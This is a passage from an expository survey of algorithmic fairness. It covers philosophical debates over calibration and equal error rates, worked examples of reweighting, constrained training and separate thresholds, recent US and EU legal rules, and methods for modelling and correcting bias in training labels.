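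Unequal ratios also appear where nobody has weighed the mistakes differently. The ratio is 3 in Hedden's room A and 1 in his room B, and the court with a single threshold has ratios of 1.3 and 0.2. As Hedden notes, Hellman treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof, so her position is compatible with his.

### Doubts about calibration

Loi and Heitz argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the scores. They define unfairness as discrimination, which means treating people worse because of their group, in a way that would leave the group worse off if it happened often. In their first example, Ann and Bob use a service that scores each film by how likely the viewer is to enjoy it. Watching a film they like is worth 1 and watching one they dislike is worth −1, so they should watch any film they have a more than 50% chance of liking. The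 scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob often picks the wrong films.

Equal error rates would not protect him. Suppose the service wrongly recommends as many films to men as to women, but the men have a 10% chance of enjoying those films and the women have a 40% chance. Each bad recommendation then leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

Their other example is a judge who sees only the labels "high risk" and "low risk". Men and women have different thresholds, chosen to make each error rate the same for both sexes, so the labels are not equally reliable for men and women. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, the detention of people who would not have reoffended. Harmless men and harmless women suffer it equally often, so Loi and Heitz find no discrimination. But they average the harm over harmless people only. If 50% of men and 30% of women would reoffend,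 and the false positive rate is 30% for both, the judge wrongly detains 15 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, so women are worse off when the average includes everyone.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen gives a counterexample in which 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. The hiring committee judges 90% of qualified and 90% of unqualified applicants correctly, whatever their sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified (84%), and 66 women, of whom 18 are qualified (27%). Researchers who sent the committee identical applications under male and female names would find no bias. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no reason, on grounds of fairness, to correct the gap between these percentages by favouring men.

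Lippert-Rasmussen then uses Long's argument to challenge calibration. An unqualified man has a 10% chance of approval and would have the same chance if he were a woman, so he has no reason to wish he were one, and no complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen asks why sentencing can't be fair without calibration if hiring can. He rejects several possible answers, such as that punishment harms people while a job benefits them, or that the state passes sentences while private firms hire.

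The committee gives yes-or-no verdicts, so it violates equal predictive value, which Hedden had already rejected as a requirement of fairness. The two philosophers disagree more directly if the committee has to state a probability. To be calibrated, it would have to give an approved man an 84% chance of being qualified and an approved woman 27%, even when their applications were identical. Hedden considers a similar case, in which the coins have no labels but everyone in room A has a 0.1 coin and everyone in room B has a 0.3 coin. A calibrated predictor must then base its predictions on which room a person is in. If fairness cannot require both calibration and ignoring people's groups, Hedden would drop the requirement to ignore groups.

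Practice offers some support for that choice. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that COMPAS overstates women's risk relative to men's, so a judge who ignored sex would detain some women while releasing more dangerous men. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved this in 2016.

Lippert-Rasmussen tentatively proposes that miscalibration in sentencing is unfair unless it reflects a difference in base rates. That exception seems to excuse a tool that overstates women's risk because women reoffend less. One way to distinguish using sex in hiring from using it in Wisconsin is that the first would disadvantage women again because of past discrimination, while the second spares them needless detention. Lippert-Rasmussen mentions an explanation of this kind but is sceptical of it.

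*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) questions the usual reason for valuing calibration, which is that a score then means the same thing for everyone. Hu's example is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8 from a model that is calibrated by race and by age. Among people with that score, 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds have the outcome, but only 67.5% of women and 70% of young white women do. Calibration by race cannot settle which of these percentages is Emily's risk, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Hu allows that there may be other reasons to want calibration, but a judge who knows only that a score is calibrated by race does not know that two people with the same score are equally risky.

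### Calibrated discrimination

Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that calibration is also compatible with deliberate discrimination. Suppose the court with two risk levels wanted to favour group B. It could ignore what it knows about B's members and give all 100 the group's average risk, 28%. The scores would be calibrated, because 28 of the 100 would reoffend. Everyone in B would go free, including the 20 people with a 60% risk, while the 50 people in group A with that risk would go to jail.

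A bank that wants to refuse black applicants can score everyone by neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. If black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups. If most black applicants live where defaults are common, the bank can turn most of them away, including many who would have repaid. Banks in the United States once did something similar, known as redlining, which is now illegal.

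An audit of calibration would find nothing wrong. To catch the bank, an auditor would have to ask what information it left out and whether using it would have improved the predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that an inexperienced designer could cause the same harm by accidentally omitting an important feature.

### A test, a piece of evidence or a goal

Some of these disagreements are about what "fairness" means. Hu observes that Hedden means fairness to individuals with respect to their group, Long means fair procedure, and Loi and Heitz mean the absence of discrimination, so an objection to one account may not apply to the others.

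Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, notes that people who audit models tend to treat a criterion as necessary for fairness, while people who train models to satisfy one tend to treat it as sufficient. Hedden's coins are a counterexample to treating equal error rates as necessary, and redlining is a counterexample to treating calibration as sufficient. Fleisher proposes that meeting or violating a criterion is only evidence of fairness or unfairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on what else people know about the model and its setting.

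On this view, the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates is weak evidence of a double standard, because a single threshold would also produce a gap when base rates differ. The same gap between two groups with equal base rates would be much more suspicious. Hedden's rooms have equal base rates but very different spreads of risk, and he thinks real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads.

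A government might also pursue equal error rates as a policy goal, even if the model was already fair. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a 2023 revision of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue for judging a model by its consequences. They prove that when a college wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class, imposing any of several popular fairness criteria will almost always give it less of both than it could have had.

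Hedden compares the choice to a city's decision about a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. The city can keep the charge if it can cut taxes for low earners, and a society can likewise often correct an injustice without changing the predictive model. He accepts that whoever builds the model may have no power over taxes or policing, and may then have good reason to alter a model that is fair in itself.

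Corbett-Davies and colleagues recount that Idaho legislators considered a bill in 2019 to require equal error rates across groups in every tool for assessing defendants before trial. The bill failed. In the county with two risk levels, it would have forced the court to treat some people differently from others with the same risk, and the legislature would have had to explain what that was meant to achieve.

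## How is a model made to satisfy a chosen definition?

An organisation can impose its chosen definition before, during or after training. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) calls these approaches pre-processing, which changes the training data; in-processing, which adds the definition to the goal of training; and post-processing, which changes the output of a finished model. The methods below accept the existing labels and enforce a pattern in the results without modelling how the data became biased. Researchers can instead derive weights from an explicit model of the bias.

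### Before training: weights

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed weighting the training records so that a person's group no longer predicts their label. The weight compares how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated with how common it actually is:

*w*(*a*, *y*) = P(*a*) × P(*y*) / P(*a*, *y*)

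P(*a*) is the share of records that belong to group *a*, P(*y*) is the share with label *y*, and P(*a*, *y*) is the share with both. Of the employer's 2,000 people, half are in group B and 40% have a good review. If group and review were unrelated, people in B with good reviews would make up 20% of the records. They make up 15%, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.20/0.15, or 1.33.

| | People | People if group and review were unrelated | Weight |
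|---|---|---|---|
| A, good review | 500 | 400 | 0.8 |
| A, no good review | 500 | 600 | 1.2 |
| B, good review | 300 | 400 | 1.33 |
| B, no good review | 700 | 600 | 0.86 |

These weights make the weighted share of positive labels 40% in both groups without changing any label. During training, a mistake about someone in B with a good review counts as 1.33 mistakes, while the same mistake in A counts as 0.8. Suppose that in both groups, half the people with a certain work history have good reviews. A model trained without the weights would give them all a score of 0.5. If group membership is one of the model's inputs, the weights raise the score to 0.61 in B and lower it to 0.40 in A.

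Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the labels, which they call massaging. The employer would relabel 100 people in B as good and 100 in A as not good, again making both groups 40% positive. The employer would choose borderline cases, identified by a preliminary model, to reduce accuracy as little as possible. A third method duplicates some records and deletes others.

They tested these methods on census data in which the share of high earners was 19.5 percentage points higher among men than among women. A decision tree, which classifies people through a series of simple questions, predicted high income for a share of men 16.5 points higher than the share of women. Duplicating and deleting borderline records cut this gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86% to 84%. Reweighting kept accuracy high, but the two methods that concentrate on borderline cases balanced accuracy and disparity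 better overall.

Weighting the training data does not guarantee demographic parity. The weights equalise the rate of positive labels across groups, but demographic parity requires the same share of each group to score above the threshold, which also depends on how each group's scores are spread.

### During training: a penalty

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, work on the decisions directly. They look for the model with the fewest errors among those that keep the gap between groups within a chosen tolerance. In simplified form, the training program minimises

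error rate + λ × (gap − tolerance)

where λ is the size of the penalty. The procedure trains a model, measures the gap, raises λ if the gap is too large, and trains again.

Each round can use an ordinary training program, because the penalty can be divided among individual predictions. With demographic parity and two groups of equal size, accepting someone from the over-selected group adds δ to the penalty, and accepting someone from the other group subtracts δ. Accepting a person with score *r* is an error with probability 1 − *r*, and rejecting them is an error with probability *r*. The threshold that minimises expected error plus penalty therefore moves from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ/2 in the over-selected group and to 0.5 − δ/2 in the other.

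Suppose the employer's model has four possible scores, all calibrated.

| Score | People in A (with a good review) | People in B (with a good review) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 350 (315) | 110 (99) |
| 0.6 | 150 (90) | 80 (48) |
| 0.4 | 150 (60) | 240 (96) |
| 0.1 | 350 (35) | 570 (57) |

Without a penalty, the employer accepts everyone who scores 0.6 or more, which is 50% of A and 19% of B. These decisions stay the same until δ reaches 0.2, where the thresholds are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Just past that point, the model rejects the 150 people in A who score 0.6 and accepts the 240 people in B who score 0.4, so it accepts 35% of A and 43% of B. Neither model satisfies demographic parity, but the employer can satisfy it by using the second model for a random 80% of people and the first for the rest, which accepts 38% of each group. For this reason, the method of Agarwal and colleagues normally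 returns a random mixture of models. An organisation that doesn't want to make decisions by chance can use a single model and tolerate some remaining gap.

A model trained this way can make decisions without data on anyone's group. It applies the charge according to the group membership that a person's other features suggest, so the correction works through the same proxies that made deleting the group column useless. If someone's features imply an 80% chance of belonging to A, the expected charge is 0.8δ − 0.2δ, and with δ at 0.2 their threshold is 0.56.

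The same approach works for equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not for calibration or equal predictive value, because those definitions compare people who received the same prediction, and changing the model changes who those people are.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with reweighting, relabelling and separate thresholds on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and Dutch occupations. Nearly every method reduced the disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy, although errors rose noticeably in the Dutch data. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity. Separate thresholds removed it almost entirely, but sometimes with more errors than their method made for the same result.

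### After training: separate thresholds

An organisation may have bought its model from someone else, or may not want to retrain it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to adjust such a model using only its scores, the recorded outcomes and each person's group. They calculate the true and false positive rates that every possible threshold would produce in each group. Plotted against each other, these rates form what statisticians call an ROC curve. The employer's scores give these points on the two curves:

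| Lowest score accepted | A: true positive rate | A: false positive rate | B: true positive rate | B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63% | 7% | 33% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 81% | 19% | 49% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 37% | 81% | 27% |

Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in both groups, which puts their two points at the same height. If the employer keeps a cutoff of 0.6 for A and lowers B's to 0.4, people with good reviews have an 81% chance of acceptance in either group. The employer accepts another 240 people from B, of whom 96 have a good review. Its error rate, measured against the reviews, rises from 19.3% to 21.7%. With these scores, the employer cannot meet equal opportunity with fewer errors.

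Equalized odds is harder to reach, because the false positive rates are still 19% and 27%. No cutoff for A gives both a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 27%. The employer has to make its decisions about A worse, for instance by accepting a random 10% of the people below the cutoff and rejecting a random 2% of those above it. The overall error rate rises to 23.6%, and two people in A with identical records may get different decisions.

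Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouped by whether the borrower was Asian, black, Hispanic or white. They imagined a lender that profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared its profit under each rule with the most it could earn by choosing a threshold for each group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
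|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for all groups, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. Demographic parity reversed this. The percentages are illustrative, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account. About 18% of people at the usual cutoff for a prime-rate loan defaulted by that measure, compared with about 2% for an individual new loan.

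Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because the lender has to predict as badly for every group as it does for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a lender with a single threshold has little reason to improve its predictions about a small group, whose members are the ones harmed by its mistakes. Under equalized odds, the lender bears the loss from those mistakes and can reduce it by collecting better data.

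They also proved that if the original score is close to the best possible, adjusting it produces a model close to the best one that satisfies the definition. That model may still be much less accurate than the unadjusted one, so they recommend separate thresholds only when better features or more data are no longer an option.

The method provides no way to determine whether a score needed correcting. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two constructed cases. In one, a lender adds points for group membership, or for a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, the lender uses only wealth, which directly determines the chance of repayment and differs between groups. The scores, outcomes and groups have the same statistical relationship in both cases, so imposing equalized odds changes the scores in the same way. That change removes an advantage based on group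 membership in the first case but creates one in the second.

### What a loss of accuracy means

In recent tests, too, correction has reduced accuracy only slightly. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. He measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter. One of his fairness measures was the disparate-impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. US employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

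A simple model without any sensitive features had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67. A neural network had a higher AUC, 0.792, but a lower ratio, 0.58. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second one that predicts people's groups from its output, reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

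Kamiran and Calders worked out why closing a gap can reduce accuracy only slightly. If an organisation changes decisions at random, accuracy falls in proportion to how much of the gap it closes. If it has scores, it can change the least certain decisions first, many of which were almost as likely to be wrong as right. Accuracy falls faster as the remaining decisions become more certain. If a model reproduces the records perfectly, every changed decision is an error, so closing the employer's 20-point gap would lower accuracy by at least half of that, or 10 points.

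That figure measures agreement with the managers' reviews. Suppose the perfect model accepts the 500 people in A and the 300 in B who have good reviews, and the employer corrects it by accepting another 200 people from B.

| | Accuracy on the reviews | True accuracy if the reviews are right | True accuracy if managers marked down 200 good workers in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 100% | 100% | 90% |
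| After correction | 90% | 90% | 80% to 100% |

In the last column, accuracy is 100% if the employer picks exactly the 200 workers whom managers marked down, and 80% if it picks none of them. Measured against the reviews, the corrected model's accuracy is 90% in every case. So a measured loss of 10 points could mean a true loss of 10 points, a true gain of 10 points, or anything in between. A correction that hardly changes measured accuracy may still select the wrong people. This problem affects Alcarva's figures less than most, because his labels are recorded defaults.

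Faulty labels affect some definitions more than others. The employer can verify demographic parity even if every review is wrong, although wrong reviews still influence whom the model selects. Equal opportunity compares only people with good reviews. If managers marked down 200 good workers in B, a model could reject all of them and still pass the test, because they do not count as positives. Hardt and colleagues warn that the outcome may be biased and advise organisations to choose a reliable one.

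Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. They insist on it anyway, because any other measure would require assumptions about whose labels are wrong and would favour methods built on the same assumptions. This is a fair reason for caution in comparing methods, but scoring against the recorded labels also assumes that they are all correct.

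### What the law allows

Reweighting and constrained training require data on people's groups only while the model is being built. Separate thresholds require the group of every new applicant, so they create the most legal risk. Kamiran and Calders ruled out using group membership in decisions partly because an organisation might be sued for reverse discrimination.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoff scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If an employer's model counts as such a test, using a cutoff of 0.6 for one race and 0.4 for another would be illegal.

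The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) revised its regulation under the act on April 22, 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a neutral practice that harms one group more than another. The new rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, a use previously allowed as an exception to the ban.

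The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. It gives lenders less legal reason to correct a model that never uses race but turns away more black applicants. Setting separate thresholds by race is plainly risky under the rule. Reweighting is harder to classify, because the lender uses race to build the model but applies the same formula to everyone. The consumer-law organisation NCLC reports that a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule.

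The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of July 8, 2026, amends the AI Act to let more organisations use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. It calls this work a substantial public interest. The original act let only providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data for this purpose. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex. The amendment extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems whose biases are likely to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination.

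The new Article 4a, in the text that the European Union published, allows this only when strictly necessary and under six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation restricts reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
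- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data.

The amendment also postpones the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 4a covers the processing of data, while equality law determines whether a decision may depend on someone's group. Equality law varies by field and permits some measures in favour of disadvantaged groups. Kamiran and Calders describe a strict example, the European Court of Justice's 2011 ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men from December 21, 2012, even though male drivers had more accidents. The duty to delete data is also easier to meet with some methods than with others. A company can calculate weights from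 ethnic data, train its model and erase the data, but to use separate thresholds it would have to ask every new applicant for their ethnicity.

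## How can bias in the training labels be modelled and undone?

Researchers who want to recover the true labels, and not just meet a fairness definition, start with a bias model, an explicit assumption about how the true labels became the recorded ones. They then reverse the assumed process.

### Good workers marked down at random

Suppose the employer's managers review group A accurately and never praise poor work, but mark down a share *v* of the good workers in group B. Suppose also that they choose these workers at random, so that nothing else in the records affects who loses a good review. Among people in B with any given set of features, the recorded share of good reviews is then the true share multiplied by (1 − *v*). Dividing by the same number undoes the bias:

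P(true) = P(observed) / (1 − *v*)

If *v* is 40%, the observed rate of 0.30 is corrected to 0.50, so 500 of the 1,000 people in B did good work and managers marked down 200 of them. If *v* is 20%, the rate is corrected to 0.375, so 375 people did good work and managers marked down 75 of them.

This correction comes from research on data in which a recorded positive is reliable but a missing one may be an oversight. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of that research, reports that most methods assume positives go missing at random. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) calls this assumption the most widely used and the most restrictive. For example, managers who are biased against a group may still find it harder to mark down an outstanding worker than an average one, in which case positives would not go missing at random.

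A slightly richer model allows mistakes in both directions. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give the general formula. If managers mark down a share *v* of good workers and overrate a share *u* of the others, then

P(observed) = (1 − *v* − *u*) × P(true) + *u*

If *v* is 40% and *u* is 10%, an observed rate of 0.30 corresponds to a true rate of 0.40, so the same 300 good reviews now imply 400 good workers in B instead of 500.

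The employer can train an ordinary model on the reviews and correct its scores for B afterwards, or it can correct the training itself. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) corrects the training by changing the penalties so that the average penalty on the faulty labels equals the penalty on the true ones. If managers mark down 40% of good workers and overrate nobody, the penalty for rejecting someone in B with a good review rises from 1 to 1.67, and the penalty for accepting them falls from 0 to −0.67. The other penalties stay the same. A model that rejects all of B makes 500 true mistakes, and its total penalty on the reviews is 300 × 1.67, which is also 500. A model that accepts all of B also makes 500 true mistakes, and its total penalty is 700 − 300 × 0.67, or 500.

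All of these corrections need a value for *v*. The reviews alone are not enough to estimate it, because few positives and a low recording rate look the same in the data, as *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains.

### The closest labels to the truth

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2020) assume that whoever assigned the labels was trying to be accurate but was biased against certain groups. Mathematically, they treat the observed labels as the closest labels to the true ones that contain a set amount of bias.

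Take people in B with the same features. Let *p* be the true probability that they do good work and *q* the probability that managers give them a good review. Jiang and Nachum measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

*q* ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)]

This is 0 when *q* equals *p* and grows as they move apart. The assumption is that the managers' values of *q* make the average distance as small as possible, given that *q* averages only 0.30 across group B. The usual way to solve such a problem is to add a charge of λ for each unit of *q* and minimise the total. Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives

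ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)] = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − λ

The fraction *q* / (1 − *q*) is the odds of a good review, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. The equation therefore says that bias multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, *e*^−λ. Undoing it means multiplying the observed odds by *e*^λ:

true odds = observed odds × *e*^λ

The employer can apply this correction by weighting the reviews. Each good review in B gets a weight of *e*^λ / (1 + *e*^λ), and every other review in B gets 1 / (1 + *e*^λ). For any set of features, the weighted share of good reviews then equals *p*. Jiang and Nachum prefer weighting to relabelling because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

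The preprint *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proves that training on the weighted reviews is equivalent to training on the true labels with a slightly different mix of people, because the weights make some kinds of people count for more. A flexible model with unlimited data fits each kind of person separately, so the mix doesn't matter. With limited data, the guarantee is weak. The bound on the model's error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(4 + 2*D*)), where *n* is the number of records and *D* the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data. The bound shrinks faster if the features overlap so much that they vary in only a few ways.

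### How the method finds λ

The method has no measure of how biased the managers were, so it finds λ by trial and error. It trains a model with equal weights and compares the share of B that the model predicts to be positive with the share overall. If B's share is lower, it raises λ, recalculates the weights and trains again.

Suppose everyone in B has the same features and so the same score, everyone in A scores 0.50, and only B's reviews need correcting. With the step size Jiang and Nachum used in their experiments, λ rises by the gap between B's average score and the overall average.

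| Round | Average score in B | Overall average | New λ | Weight of a good review in B | Weight of any other review in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.341 | 0.421 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Final | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The loop settles at λ = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The 300 good reviews in B then have a total weight of 210, the same total as the other 700.

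The loop stops there only because the method assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness definition, in this case demographic parity. It does not test whether managers marked anyone down. If B really had only 300 good workers, λ would still rise to ln(7/3), and the employer would train its model as if B had 200 more. Jiang and Nachum acknowledge that recovering the true labels is impossible without some assumption of this kind.

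The choice of which groups to correct is another assumption. If the employer lists both A and B, the loop lowers A's scores and raises B's until they meet at about 0.40. This implies that managers overrated A as well as underrating B. In their tests on census data, Jiang and Nachum listed men, women, black people and white people as groups to correct.

Checking equal opportunity properly requires the true labels, but Jiang and Nachum have to use the observed ones, which leave out the good workers whom managers marked down.

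They compared their weights with separate thresholds and with a penalty during training, using five datasets and four fairness criteria. Their method left the smallest gap in 15 of the 20 comparisons. On the census data, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.117 to 0.004 but raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. On data about crime in American communities, the error rate rose from 12% to 30%. These error rates were calculated as if the observed labels were correct, so they don't measure whether the method recovered the true labels.

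In another experiment, they took a standard set of images of handwritten digits and relabelled a random fifth of the training images as 2s. They then set the method a target of 10% for the share of 2s among its predictions, which is the true share.

| Training method | Accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 97.9% |
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.2% |
| Biased labels, changing the finished model's output | 89.8% |
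| Biased labels, penalty during training | 94.1% |
| Biased labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 97.0% |

This is good evidence that the weights work when somebody knows the true base rate. They worked even though the experiment broke the method's assumption that the labeller is trying to be accurate, since such a labeller would not call a clear 7 a 2. But an employer would already have solved most of its problem if it knew how many good workers group B had.

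### Why the form of the bias model matters

Correcting for random marking down with *v* at 40% and applying Jiang and Nachum's correction with λ at ln(7/3) both turn an observed probability of 0.30 into 0.50, but the two methods give different probabilities for almost everyone else in B.

| Observed score in B | Corrected for random marking down | Corrected by Jiang and Nachum's method |
|---|---|---|
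| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 1.50 (impossible) | 0.95 |

(If scores in B vary, the loop will settle on a somewhat different λ, but the pattern is the same.) An employer with a threshold of 0.5 would make the same decisions under both corrections, because both put the dividing line at an observed 0.30. An employer that wanted to be 80% sure of each person would accept someone with an observed 0.60 under the first correction and reject them under the second.

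The two corrections reflect different beliefs about the managers. In the first, managers mark down 40% of good workers whatever their features. In the second, they mark down 12% of the good workers whose features give them a 90% chance of doing good work, but 52% of those whose features give them a 20% chance. The second pattern fits managers who recognise an obviously strong worker in either group but give only members of A the benefit of the doubt. The last row of the table shows that some data rule out the first model. If only a tenth of the people in B with certain features lack a good review, managers cannot have marked down 40% of the good workers among them.

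The second correction also fits the earlier scenario in which group B began with 1,400 employees and lost 400 of its 700 good ones before the reviews. Such losses multiply the odds of a good review by the share of good workers who stayed, here 300/700, according to Sharma and Deshpande's formula for missing records. Jiang and Nachum's method undoes this by multiplying the odds by 7/3. So the same weights can correct for managers who withheld the benefit of the doubt and for good workers who left, as long as the employer wants to predict the performance of people like the original 1,400.

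Sharma and Deshpande show that all the bias models they consider, including random marking down and missing records, preserve the order of people within a group. If one person in B is more likely than another to do good work, the first is also more likely to have a good review. Correcting for the bias therefore never moves anyone in B ahead of anyone else in B. For a yes-or-no decision, it amounts to choosing a different threshold for the group. If managers marked down only those members of B who had taken parental leave, the order within B would be wrong, and neither correction would repair it.

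Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) make a similar objection to all these methods in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. Reweighting records and adjusting the penalties for mistakes both depend on strong assumptions about how bias enters the labels, which may be false in practice.

### Recovering the best model without knowing *v*

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, found conditions under which an organisation does not need to estimate *v*. Under these conditions, if it trains a model on the biased labels and requires equal opportunity, also measured on those labels, it gets the model that would have been best on the true labels.

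Suppose, for example, that half the people in each of the employer's groups have relevant experience. In both groups, 80% of the experienced people and 20% of the others do good work, which makes 500 good workers in each group. Managers review group A accurately but mark down a random 40% of the good workers in group B.

| | People in B | Good workers | Good reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 500 | 400 | 240 |
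| Not experienced | 500 | 100 | 60 |

The best rule is to accept everyone with experience. But only 48% of the experienced people in B have a good review, so a model that minimises errors on the reviews will reject all of B.

| Model | Errors on the reviews | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept experienced people in A and nobody in B | 500 | 700 |
| Accept experienced people in both groups | 520 | 400 |
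| Accept nobody | 800 | 1,000 |
| Accept everybody | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Equal opportunity rules out the first model, which finds 80% of the people with good reviews in A and none in B. The second model meets the requirement because it finds 80% in both groups, 400 of 500 in A and 240 of 300 in B. Requiring equal opportunity therefore adds 20 errors measured against the reviews but removes 300 true errors.

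The proof generalises both parts of this example. Because managers choose at random whom to mark down, they remove the same share of good reviews from experienced and inexperienced people in B. The best model's true positive rate in B therefore stays the same, and the model still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased labels. Blum and Stangl then show that, among the models that satisfy equal opportunity, the lowest number of errors is always achieved by one of three: the best model, the model that accepts nobody or the model that accepts everybody. The last step is to find when the best model beats the other two. A model can no longer reject everyone in B without also rejecting the people with good reviews in A, where the labels are accurate and the extra errors count in full.

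The theorem has several conditions:

- The best model accepts the same share of both groups, and the groups have equal base rates.
- The best model has the same error rate, η, in both groups, and is equally likely to be wrong about each person.
- The bias affects only group B, and depends on people's true labels but not on their features.
- The model can apply a different rule to each group.
- The amount of data is unlimited.
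- The error rate η and group B's share of the population, *r*, are small enough.

For random marking down, the last condition simplifies to

1 − 2η > 2*rv*(1 − η)

In the example, η is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5, so the theorem holds for any *v* below 75%. If B makes up no more than a third of the population and η is below 0.25, it holds for any *v* below 100%, even if some of B's records are also missing. But if experience predicted good work less well, with 60% of experienced people and 40% of the others doing good work, accepting experienced people in both groups would produce 840 errors on the reviews. Accepting nobody would produce 800, so training would choose a model that rejects all 2,000 people.

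The condition on base rates is the hardest to accept. Suppose managers reviewed everyone accurately, and B had 300 good workers because only a sixth of its members had experience. Accepting experienced people would still be the best rule, but it would accept 44% of the good workers in B and 80% of those in A, so equal opportunity would rule it out. The employer doesn't need to know *v*, but it does need to know that the groups have the same base rate of good workers, which is what is in dispute.

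Closely related definitions do not work as well. Equalized odds also compares false positive rates. Judged by the reviews, the best model in the example appears to have a false positive rate of 20% in A and 37% in B, because 260 of the 700 people in B without a good review have experience. Most of those 260 are good workers whom managers marked down. Training under equalized odds would therefore reject the best model.

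Blum and Stangl also tested reweighting. When *v* is 40%, their formula gives each good review in B a weight of 7/3, the same ratio as Jiang and Nachum's. This recovers the best model if the only bias is that managers mark people down, but it can fail when there is a second bias. Suppose the features identify good workers perfectly, a quarter of each group is good, and B has 1,200 members. If 600 of the 900 other workers are missing from the records and managers mark down half of the 300 good ones, then 150 of the remaining 600 people have a good review. This is 25%, the same as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of B's good workers now have bad reviews, and a model that rejects everyone in B makes no more errors on the reviews than the best model does. Requiring equal opportunity still recovers the best model here.

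### Extensions and a test

Sharma and Deshpande proved that, when the other conditions hold, equal opportunity recovers the best model if and only if the limits on η, *r* and the amount of bias are met. They also relaxed some of the other conditions by letting the best model's chance of error vary from person to person, provided that it never exceeds a fixed limit and base rates remain equal.

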